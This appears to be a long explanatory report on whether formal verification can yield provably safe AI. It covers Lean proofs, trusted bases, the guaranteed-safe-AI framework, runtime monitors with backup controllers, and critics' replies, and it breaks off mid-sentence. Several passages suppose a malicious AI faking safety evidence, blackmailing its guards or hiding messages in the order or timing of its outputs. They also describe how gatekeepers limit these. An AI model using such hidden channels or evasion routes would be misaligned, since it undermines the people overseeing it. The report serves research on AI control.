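# Will New Formal Languages and Verification Tools Deliver Provably Safe AI?

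## What formal verification proves, and four meanings of "provably safe AI"

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated property in every case the property covers. Engineers have long used it on small, critical pieces of technology such as processors, compilers and the cores of operating systems. In the 2020s several research groups proposed extending it to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system and that mathematical guarantees plausibly could. This proposal and others like it depend on languages for describing systems exactly, programs that check proofs, and AI models that write the proofs. Critics doubt that such tools can address the dangers that matter. Much of the disagreement is about what a proof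 of this kind establishes, and about which object.

### One function, ten tests and a proof

Consider one function in the software of a drug pump. It receives a requested dose in milligrams and passes the request on, unless the request exceeds a maximum, in which case it returns the maximum. In Lean, a programming language in which people also write proofs, the function takes two lines:

```
def cap (request limit : Nat) : Nat :=
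  if request > limit then limit else request
```

`Nat` stands for the whole numbers from zero upwards. The specification, meaning the precise statement of what the function must do, has two clauses. The result never exceeds the limit, and a request within the limit comes back unchanged. Without the second clause, a function that always returned zero would qualify, and the pump would treat nobody. Writing $r$ for the request and $m$ for the limit, the specification is

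$$\text{for all } r, m:\quad \text{cap}(r,m) \le m \quad\text{and}\quad \big(r \le m \Rightarrow \text{cap}(r,m) = r\big).$$

Suppose a tester sets the limit to 400 and tries ten requests: 0, 1, 50, 100, 399, 400, 401, 500, 1,000 and 10,000. All ten answers are right, which establishes only that the function is right for those ten requests. If the pump stores each number in 32 binary digits, there are about 4.3 billion possible requests for every limit and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of request and limit. Testing every pair at a billion pairs a second would take more than 580 years. Even if the tester had drawn the ten inputs at random from the pump's real use, ten passes would rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%.

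A faulty version might compare only the lowest sixteen binary digits of the request with the limit. This version passes all ten tests, but it approves a dose of 65,636 milligrams because the lowest sixteen binary digits of 65,636 equal 100, which is below the limit of 400.

The proof for the correct version has two cases. If the request is greater than the limit, the function returns the limit, which does not exceed itself, and the second clause does not apply. If the request is not greater than the limit, the function returns it unchanged, and the result is at most the limit. The proof mentions no particular number, so it holds for all of them. For the faulty version, the same argument fails in the second case, where the bug is, because knowing that the lowest digits are at most the limit does not show that the full request is.

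In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the programmer and researcher Keles (2026) writes that verification makes "for all" claims while testing makes "there exists" claims. A failed test shows that a bug exists, and anyone can read the report and reproduce it. Passed tests show that there are no bugs only if they cover every possible case.

Testing falls further short for AI systems than for a dose cap, because nobody can list the inputs in advance and some users deliberately look for ones that cause failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. They add that extensive testing can support a numerical estimate, but only while conditions stay the same. For example, a driverless car's million safe miles are weaker evidence once other motorists have learned to drive more aggressively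 around it.

Tests can still be a starting point for proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the technology news site OpenNET, those libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of semi-random input and check for crashes. The researchers automatically converted the tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash. While doing so, it found hundreds of bugs that the fuzzing had missed.

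### From specification to checked result

A toolchain is the set of languages, solvers, libraries and checkers used to get from a specification to a verified result. It begins with a specification language, a notation in which every expression has one exact meaning. "At most the limit" is easy to write in such a language, but "the patient comes to no harm" is hard to write until someone has defined harm and what counts as causing it.

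The program comes next. Its author may write it in the same language as the specification, as with `cap`, or a tool may translate an existing program into a mathematical description of what it does. The level of detail in the description matters. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports proofs, down to the level of individual machine instructions, about the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

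Toolchains differ in how they find the proof. In some, an automatic solver does it unaided. The solver searches for a counterexample to the specification, here "a request and a limit for which the result exceeds the limit", and either finds one or establishes that none exists. For the dose cap this is instant. In *We have proof automation now*, the engineer Langley (2026) complains that on harder problems a solver can run for hours with no hint of whether it will ever finish, and that regular users develop an intuition for how to phrase their programs so that the solver can handle them.

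Other toolchains use a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq. The user writes out the proof, and the software checks every step. Proof assistants can handle far deeper statements than solvers can, but they take more labour. Langley cites seL4, a verified operating-system core, whose team spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation.

The kernel is the last stage of a proof assistant's toolchain. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes Lean's kernel as a small trusted component through which every proof must pass. Mistakes by the editor, the automation, or the human or AI author do no harm as long as the kernel rejects the faulty proofs that result. Many solver-based tools have no such stage, so their users have to trust the solver itself, which is a much larger program than a kernel.

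### Why the author of a proof need not be trusted

Finding a proof is a search. If each step offers ten plausible moves, a twenty-step proof is one of $10^{20}$ possible paths. Checking the proof only requires confirming, for each of the twenty steps, that the cited rule yields the stated line. This takes no insight, and the work grows roughly with the length of the proof, not with the number of possible paths.

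The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how large the gap can be. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The statement takes two lines, which rely on definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker verified the exported proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They did not need to wait for mathematicians to understand the new ideas in the proof.

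Checking a proof is easy only compared with finding one. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), notes proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines and says the current way of running external checkers will not scale to that size.

A recipient can therefore accept a proof from someone they have no reason to trust. Langley observes that once the statement is right, what matters is that a proof exists, and its contents hardly matter. The idea predates language models. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes "proof-carrying code", in which an untrusted supplier sends a program together with a proof that it is safe to run. The supplier's theorem prover can be large and ugly, but the recipient's checker has to be small, simple and readable, because a bug in the checker is a security hole.

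The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which might exploit a flaw in the software or quietly change what a theorem means. In its strictest procedure, a trusted person first writes the theorem statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, to keep hostile code from doing damage, and exports it as inert data. It replays the data through a kernel and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. An author could also cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom, so the tools list every axiom a proof uses. Sutherland found that the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

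### Soundness and the trusted base

All this assumes that the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In July 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to be unsound. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check on one kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which every statement follows, including a wrong one about drug doses. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

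A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as evidence against storing huge proofs for independent programs to recheck. Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He prefers an older design in which the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so nobody has to store the proof. De Moura replies that the false proof passed both programs only because each had its own, unrelated bug, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the Lean bug was reported. This seems a fair defence of rechecking, but only for people who keep their checkers up to date.

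Lean's developers have since verified a checker. Con-leche, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory contains none. This removes programming slips in the checker as a source of error, but users must still trust the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, and the unverified compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against compiler faults, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same ones.

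A proof still rests on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for its conclusion to hold in practice. For the dose cap, this includes the kernel and its logic, the compiler, the processor, and the assumption that requests arrive in milligrams and not micrograms. It also includes the match between Lean's whole numbers, which have no upper bound, and the pump's, which are limited to 32 digits. The specification is part of the trusted base too, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement doesn't protect the patient.

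Engineers can shrink this base. Proofs about compiled code, like Anthropic's, remove the compiler from it, but Keles points out that it still includes mathematical descriptions of the processor and of the operating system's behaviour. He would like people to say which properties were verified, and of what, instead of calling software "formally verified". Claims about "provably safe AI" should be just as specific.

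### Four things "provably safe AI" can mean

Suppose a hospital lets a neural network read patients' records and request doses from the pump. Someone who calls this arrangement provably safe could be making any of four claims. The rest of this report treats them separately, because evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The claim may concern **the neural network itself**. A trained network is a fixed, very large formula, so "for every possible record, the requested dose is at most 400" is as well defined as the specification of `cap`, but it is harder to prove. The proof for `cap` had two cases because the program has one branch, whereas a network's arithmetic can branch at thousands or millions of points, and no line of it corresponds to the limit. Some properties are harder even to state. Dalrymple and colleagues note that to verify that a chatbot never gives advice it believes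 to be harmful, one would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs.

The claim may instead concern **effects in the world**, for example that no patient suffers an overdose. A dose of 400 milligrams may be safe for one patient but dangerous for another who has failing kidneys or is getting the same drug from a second pump. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish properties that relate inputs to outputs from those that relate inputs to outcomes. Proving the second kind requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the proof is only as reliable as that model.

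A third possibility is a proof about **each output before anyone uses it**. The network attaches a proof to every request, and a gatekeeper lets the request through only if the proof checks. This proves nothing about the network in general. For a single number, a comparison with the limit is enough, and `cap` already makes it. A treatment plan or a piece of software written by the network would need the attached proof. This approach benefits most directly from how little work it takes to check a proof, since the network can stay opaque and untrusted. But if the specification is about what happens to the patient, the gatekeeper needs a world model too.

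Lastly, the claim may cover only **the ordinary software and hardware around the AI**, such as the pump's code, the encrypted link to the ward, and the chip on which the network runs. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries cover software of this kind. Such proofs can rule out ways for an attacker or a misbehaving AI system to break into or out of a machine, but they don't show that the network's decisions are sound. If the network requests 300 milligrams for a patient who needs 30, a fully verified pump with a limit of 400 will deliver 300.

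## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for closing the gap between verifying a pump and knowing that the patient using it is safe. Its supporters want mathematical guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, even when nobody understands how it works inside. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) present the boldest version in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that only proof can reliably constrain an AI system that can find every flaw in its surroundings.

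### An opponent that finds every flaw

Ordinary security relies partly on attackers missing flaws. A lock with an obscure weakness may keep burglars out for decades because none of them has thought of exploiting it. Tegmark and Omohundro want protection against an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that hacks at least as well as the best humans and is either malicious itself or used by malicious people. The obscurity of a flaw gives no protection against such an attacker.

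Their central argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states. They reason that if one of its safety properties has no proof, then some sequence of events violates the property, and a capable enough AI may find that sequence. If a proof exists, greater intelligence doesn't help the attacker, since even a superintelligence "can't do what is provably impossible".

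For a finite machine this reasoning is correct, even without relying on Gödel. One could list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either contain a violation or prove that there is none. But such a list can be extremely long, so a proof may exist that no one can find or store. The reasoning also applies only to the machine as its designers described it. An attacker who tampers with the chip can make it do things that the description leaves out, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro also call for hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys.

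They distrust the alternatives to proof because an AGI could fake evidence that a system is safe, and could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard a dangerous facility. A careful laboratory also cannot solve the problem alone, because others can run any model they obtain. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights leaked within a week.

So they would build the constraint into the machines. "Provably compliant hardware" would run only programs that carry a proof of meeting their specification. "Provable contracts" would make secure hardware check a formal rule before a drone, robot or factory acts. They give the example of terrorists who want AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. The attackers would have to get past every check, because the design software would release only designs with a safety proof, the processors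 would run only certified AI, and the DNA synthesiser and drones would not operate without their own proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover useful methods, which AI would then turn into ordinary, provable code. They do not expect anyone to verify large neural networks directly. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and conventional software can run the algorithms they find just as efficiently. Turning what a network has learned into code is the weakest step in the plan. They concede that an AI able to write out all its own knowledge as code might already have to be an AGI, and so might arrive too late. Alternatively, they suggest that a second AI could study the first one's network and extract its algorithms.

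### World model, specification and verifier

The framework that Dalrymple and colleagues published the following year does not depend on that step. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, and *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) describes the earlier plan as one member of this wider family of approaches. The AI system can stay opaque because the mathematics applies to three components around it: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that establishes how far the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the model.

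Dalrymple and colleagues cite civil engineering as grounds for optimism. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. They also argue that modelling the world may be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

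Each component can be more or less rigorous. The authors grade it by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Weakest grades | Middle grades | Strongest grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none. 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: a learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones. 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models verified against the laws of physics. 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
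| Specification (0–7) | 0: none. 1: human judges' intuitions. 2: plain language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties. 4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts. 5: AI-written parts, all audited by people | 6: comprehensive hand-written rules. 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee. 1–3: tests, from improvised to randomised. 4–5: fuzzing | 6–7: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever. 8: a search with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. 10: such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

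One system can combine world models of different rigor. A driverless car, for example, might have a very rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of pedestrians. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as probabilistic programs (code with random steps), which people can then read and audit. A world model based on physics alone would not be enough, even if the computation were feasible. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

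The proposal sketches a definition of harm for use in specifications. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. For example, a dose of 300 milligrams harms a patient who needed 30 if it makes the patient sicker than the default and the smaller dose would not have. Someone still has to choose the default and trace the later consequences of each action, which the proposal calls "to put it mildly, a challenge". It also warns against relying on rough stand-ins for harm, because a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a capable AI starts optimising for the measure. The specification therefore has to be more accurate the better the AI is at planning.

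Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees require a verifier at grade 8 or above. But their formal definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows estimates that would converge on the right answer only with unlimited computation. A developer could therefore call a system "guaranteed safe" without any proof.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, combines the components into a gatekeeper and assigns most of the work to AI. One set of AI models helps experts write the world model and the specification. Another searches for proofs. A third process trains a controller that performs well and is easy to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues think people could train the proof-writing AI without creating a new danger, since it would be exposed only to mathematics and computer science and would interact only with a theorem prover. People would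 still have to audit the world model and the specification.

### The guarantee, worked through for a power grid

Imagine an AI system that balances an electricity grid by sending instructions to power stations and batteries once a minute. The specification requires the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The controller's policy, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an instruction from what it has observed so far. The world model $m$ takes the current state of the grid and an instruction, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Chaining these together minute by minute produces a set $\mathcal{P}(m,\pi)$ of distributions over whole histories of the grid. The guarantee is then

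$$\text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}(m,\pi):\quad P(\text{the specification fails within time } T) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $T$ is a time limit and $\varepsilon$ is the largest risk that people are willing to accept.

Suppose the verifier proves that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of a violation in the next minute is at most one in a million. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance of at least one violation during the day is at most

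$$1{,}440 \times 10^{-6} = 0.00144,$$

or about one in 700. Adding the chances like this is valid even if failures tend to cluster, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

Over a year, the per-minute bounds add up to about 0.53, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. To lower the yearly bound to one in a thousand, the verifier would have to prove a limit of about two in a billion for each minute.

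All of this holds only for grids that the model covers. If the modellers did not foresee that thousands of home batteries would respond to the same price signal at the same moment, the theorem is still true but does not apply to the real grid. The real chance of a violation could then be as high as 100%.

Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a separate allowance for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\delta$ in each step, then a policy that provably never violates the specification in the model should comply in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^n$. For the grid, let $\delta$ be one in ten thousand per minute. Adding it to the proven risk gives a daily bound of

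$$1{,}440 \times (10^{-6} + 10^{-4}) \approx 0.145.$$

This is about a hundred times the proven figure, and model error accounts for 99% of it. The verifier can calculate the one-in-a-million part, but model error has to be estimated from experience with real grids. In this example, a better model could reduce the total far more than a better proof, which would barely change it.

### Models that allow for more than can happen

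The main way to reduce model error is sound overapproximation, which means using a model that allows for everything the real system can do, and possibly more. A model that allows any demand between 28 and 35 gigawatts at six o'clock is right on every evening when demand stays in that range, whereas a forecast of exactly 31.2 gigawatts is almost certain to be wrong. If the controller provably keeps the frequency steady for every value in the range, nobody needs to predict the exact demand. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of allowing too much where feasible.

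In symbols, let $R$ be the set of things the real grid can do, $M$ the set of things the model allows, and $S$ the set of safe histories. Then

$$R \subseteq M \ \text{ and }\ M \subseteq S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R \subseteq S.$$

The verifier proves the second inclusion, and the modellers have to justify the first. Enlarging $M$ makes the first easier to justify but the second harder to prove. For example, if the model allows demand to double within a minute, no controller can satisfy the specification, and the gatekeeper blocks everything. A useful model has to be wide enough to contain reality but narrow enough that some worthwhile controller meets the specification. Sceptics doubt that such a model exists for most of the problems that matter.

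Grid operators have years of records on how far wind forecasts miss, so a probability distribution describes those errors well. Other uncertainties, such as how traders will react to a new tariff or whether someone will attack the grid, may have no defensible probability. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and it is why the world model returns a set of distributions instead of one.

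Assigning a single probability to such a question can hide a serious risk. Suppose the chance of a violation is one in ten million per minute when traders behave normally and one in a thousand when they try to destabilise the grid. A modeller who guesses that sabotage has a probability of one in ten thousand gets an average risk of about two in ten million, well below the limit of one in a million. If the modeller instead lists sabotage as a possibility without assigning it a probability, the guarantee must also hold under sabotage, and the controller fails because the risk there is a thousand times the limit.

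Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour the same way. An accurate and understandable model of a person would be extraordinarily hard to build, so the world model would specify only a range of things that people might do, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for each of them. A wider range would require a more cautious controller.

### Monitoring and a backup controller

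Even a deliberately broad world model can be wrong, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking incoming measurements against it while the AI is running, and disabling the AI if the two disagree. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 restatement of Dalrymple's thesis, keeps this monitoring as an extra layer of defence. But switching off the controller of a moving car or a live power grid is unsafe unless a trustworthy backup can take over and bring the system to a safe state.

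Control engineers already have a design for this, called the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an unverified, high-performance controller that normally runs the system, a monitor that watches for imminent violations, and a simpler safety controller that takes over when necessary. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

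The traditional design requires a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, which can be difficult to build. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement by checking plans as the system runs. Each step of their version works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a condition that the system can safely maintain forever. A car's plan might end with the car parked at the roadside.
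3. A decision module uses a model of the system to check every state that the plan could lead to. If all of them are safe, the module stores the plan in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan.

If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan. The proof of safety is that the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one. Both controllers can be wrong without causing a violation. Nobody has to prove that the main controller is safe in general, only that its next command leaves the system with a safe plan to follow.

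A decision module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would never let the main controller act. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the main controller stays in charge at every step if it always leaves a way out and the other two parts work optimally. They tested the design in simulations of F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, controlled by neural networks. Two aircraft collided without the checks, but all fifteen crossed with them, staying 1,500 feet apart.

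Their proof assumes an accurate model of the aircraft, so model error remains a problem. It also assumes that the system has a safe state to fall back on. A car can stop and aircraft can circle, but shutting down a grid causes a blackout, so a grid's backup would have to keep the power flowing. For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup a smaller specification and a model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings. An unexpected event that invalidates the main model might then leave the backup's model valid.

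They also suggest authorising the AI for only a limited period, after which the backup takes over unless the verifier has approved the AI again. This makes each proof easier and lets the modellers update the model between periods, but it does not by itself reduce the long-run risk. Twenty-four hourly guarantees for the grid, each with a bound of 0.00006, still add up to a bound of 0.00144 for the day.

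### Proving that an answer is the only one

An AI that must prove its plan meets the specification can still choose among all the plans that do. A malicious AI could use that choice to hide a message in its output (steganography), for instance to a human accomplice or a poorly secured computer.

If a specification allows $N$ different outputs, the choice among them can carry up to $\log_2 N$ bits of information. For example, a plan might list twenty generators to switch on, in an order that makes no practical difference. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, so the order can carry 61 bits, enough for a word of about a dozen letters. A gatekeeper can erase any message hidden in the order by sorting the list alphabetically before anyone sees it.

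Supporters of the framework would go further and require a proof that the answer is the only one that satisfies the specification. Then $N$ is 1, and all the AI can do is give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. (The gatekeeper would also have to release answers at fixed times, or the length of the delay could carry a message.)

Most practical problems have many different good answers. One option is to limit how many the specification allows, so that the total leak stays at perhaps two bits a day. Another is to pick among the good answers at random, using a source the AI cannot influence, and to prove a limit on how far the AI could have biased the choice. A smaller permitted leak requires more computation. If the tightest practical limit is one bit per sentence, a thousand-sentence report could still hide a thousand bits, so the method suits a short list of settings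 much better than prose. It also deals only with hidden messages, so if the specification overlooks a danger, even the only answer that satisfies it may be dangerous.

### What the authors claim and what they disclaim

Dalrymple and colleagues use the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023 to describe which AI systems need guarantees. They expect that from level 3 upwards, tests will be insufficient and guarantees based on a world model will be necessary. Level 3 covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low degree of autonomy. Level 4 and above refers broadly to human-level and superhuman systems.

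Supporters disagree about how capable an AI system the guarantees could cover. Some exclude systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles, because those systems could act in ways that no existing world model allows for. Tegmark and Omohundro set no such limit and write about controlling superintelligence. The narrower claim seems easier to defend, since a proof about a physical device can be no more reliable than the physics it assumes.

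The choice of domain matters as much as the level of capability. Dalrymple looks for problems that scientists already understand in principle, that people can measure in enough detail, and whose outcomes are not too sensitive to starting conditions. He also wants cases where people have not adopted AI because it is unreliable. His candidates include balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials.

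Dalrymple and colleagues consider a wider range of applications, from code translation to household robots and climate stabilisation, and acknowledge that the more ambitious ones do not exist yet. For code translation, the world model describes little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues expect early benefits from simple devices, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in approved locations. Goldhaber and Omohundro propose a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, which would test whether the approach extends from software to physical objects.

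General-purpose chatbots are a much worse fit. Dalrymple and colleagues write that guaranteeing a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, since the same advice can help one person and hurt another. The framework aims to get useful work out of an AI whose goals may be bad, rather than to give it good goals. Dalrymple and colleagues present it as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing and research into how neural networks work.

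Proponents of guaranteed safe AI claim it has some advantages that tests lack. Outsiders can read a written specification and object to it. Rival companies or governments could rely on each other's proofs, much as parties to nuclear treaties rely on verification. And once a specification and the tools to verify against it exist, checking the next AI system should cost much less than evaluating it from scratch. The approach would not restrain a developer who declined to use a gatekeeper, and its proponents accept that a technical solution is not sufficient unless implemented globally.

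## The sceptics' case and the replies to it

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a long essay arguing that formal verification would not produce strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a program-testing library with about a million users, makes a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Neither objects to the tools. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their proposal, but he declined an offer to co-author it and disputes many of its central claims. Omohundro answered Dickson at length in the comments on the essay. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, replied to both critics in early 2025.

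### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Dickson begins with a successful use of verification by engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who used a tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but their work did not cover the descent itself or a short circuit in the lander's computer. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. If those figures are right, perfect software would lower the chance of failure only from about 50% to about 40%.

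He argues that covering the rest would require exact models and complete data about starting conditions, which nobody has for living things. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain at that resolution would fill more than a billion terabytes.

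Ammann replies that a safety proof needs only a sound overapproximation, which takes far less data than an exact simulation. Omohundro makes the same point with a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass $m$, speed $v$ and displacement $x$, and the spring has stiffness $k$, then the energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

never changes, so $|x| \le \sqrt{2E/k}$ for all time. Friction only reduces $E$, so the bound survives it. Nobody has to simulate anything.

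I think this disposes of Dickson's demand for complete simulations.

It does not answer an objection from Hatfield-Dodds, who says that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. For example, the spring's bound fails as soon as somebody pushes the weight. He would rather people list the dangers they fear and argue about those directly.

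Ammann's best example of a workable model is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody certified a limit on the approximation's error. She suggests that a monitor could catch deviations and switch to a backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds replies that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. He has a better case against the word "guaranteed", because the theorem alone doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave.

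Omohundro also points to the world's five million bridges, which rarely fall because engineers know where their equations apply. Lean could confirm that a new design follows their rules. One commenter replied that the rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand, and that a saboteur could satisfy every rule and still build a bridge that collapses. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and said the models would have to describe systems at a deeper level. His example was Rowhammer, an attack in which a program repeatedly reads certain memory cells until neighbouring bits flip, an effect that the chip's digital description does not account for.

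The sceptics have the stronger argument when an opponent is looking for gaps in the model, and Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for that situation. Ammann's position is sound for well-measured systems that nobody is attacking. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and co-authors verified part of ACAS X, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Their proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to commands, and they used simulations to study problems the proof revealed.

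### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even if the modelling problem were solved, someone would still have to write down what the AI must not do to people. Dickson takes misinformation as his example. A genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context, so truth is not the right test. A chatbot's user might also post its answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller cannot know in advance whose mind to model.

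Hatfield-Dodds argues in the comments under *Provably Safe AI* that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology. As an exercise, he asks for a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on spreading genetic changes through wild populations.

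A commenter on Dickson's essay found the same difficulty in pure software. Programmers can prove that a program resists attack because they can state what the program should do. But a program might also send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule that out, the specification would have to cover every way every other system might break. The problem is harder still in biology, where nobody has the equivalent of source code.

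Ammann answers that the specification can list the states a particular system must avoid, such as a grid frequency outside its limits, without having to capture human values. A separate requirement can cover performance. AI tools can look for gaps in the list by generating surprising cases that it permits. People can also read and dispute a written specification, whereas it is unclear how the written principles some companies use in training affect a chatbot's behaviour. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

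That concedes Dickson's example. It leaves a set of substitutes for harm that people have to choose and defend, and experience with such choices is not encouraging. A participant in the *Provably Safe AI* discussion who had worked in cryptography recalled that researchers there needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than harm. Ammann's approach at least makes a bad substitute visible.

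### Three versions of a safe DNA synthesiser

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much depends on which substitute is chosen. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan called for synthesis machines that require a proof of safety and for designs "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He noted that biologists still cannot account for about 40% of the RNA in the human body. Dickson thought such a proof would require simulating a virus in a whole human body over several years.

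Both were referring to predicting virulence, meaning how ill a given sequence would make people, which no one in the exchange claims to know how to do.

Ammann proposes **ruling out cell entry** instead, because a virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect anyone. The verifier would model whether each protein the virus encodes could interact with each protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. Each calculation would cover a patch of membrane only about 100 nanometres in radius. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000 kinds, there would be 90,000 pairs to check. That is a lot of chemistry to model, but far less than modelling a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, because they also have to enter cells.

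This improves on simulating a patient, but it has gaps. Someone would need to establish a trustworthy bound on each interaction, and the chemistry is difficult. Checking interactions in pairs may also not be enough. HIV normally uses two different human surface proteins to enter a cell, so the test would have to flag partial matches and would reject more harmless sequences. Dickson had already noted that a sequence can do damage without being a virus, for example if someone inserts it into human cells with gene-editing tools. Ammann accepts that her full plan, which adds a store of antibodies and widespread monitoring for new threats, is beyond current capabilities.

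Omohundro's version is **enforcing a list of permitted sequences**. A biosafety board decides which sequences are acceptable and signs them cryptographically. If $L$ is the approved list, the specification for the machine is just

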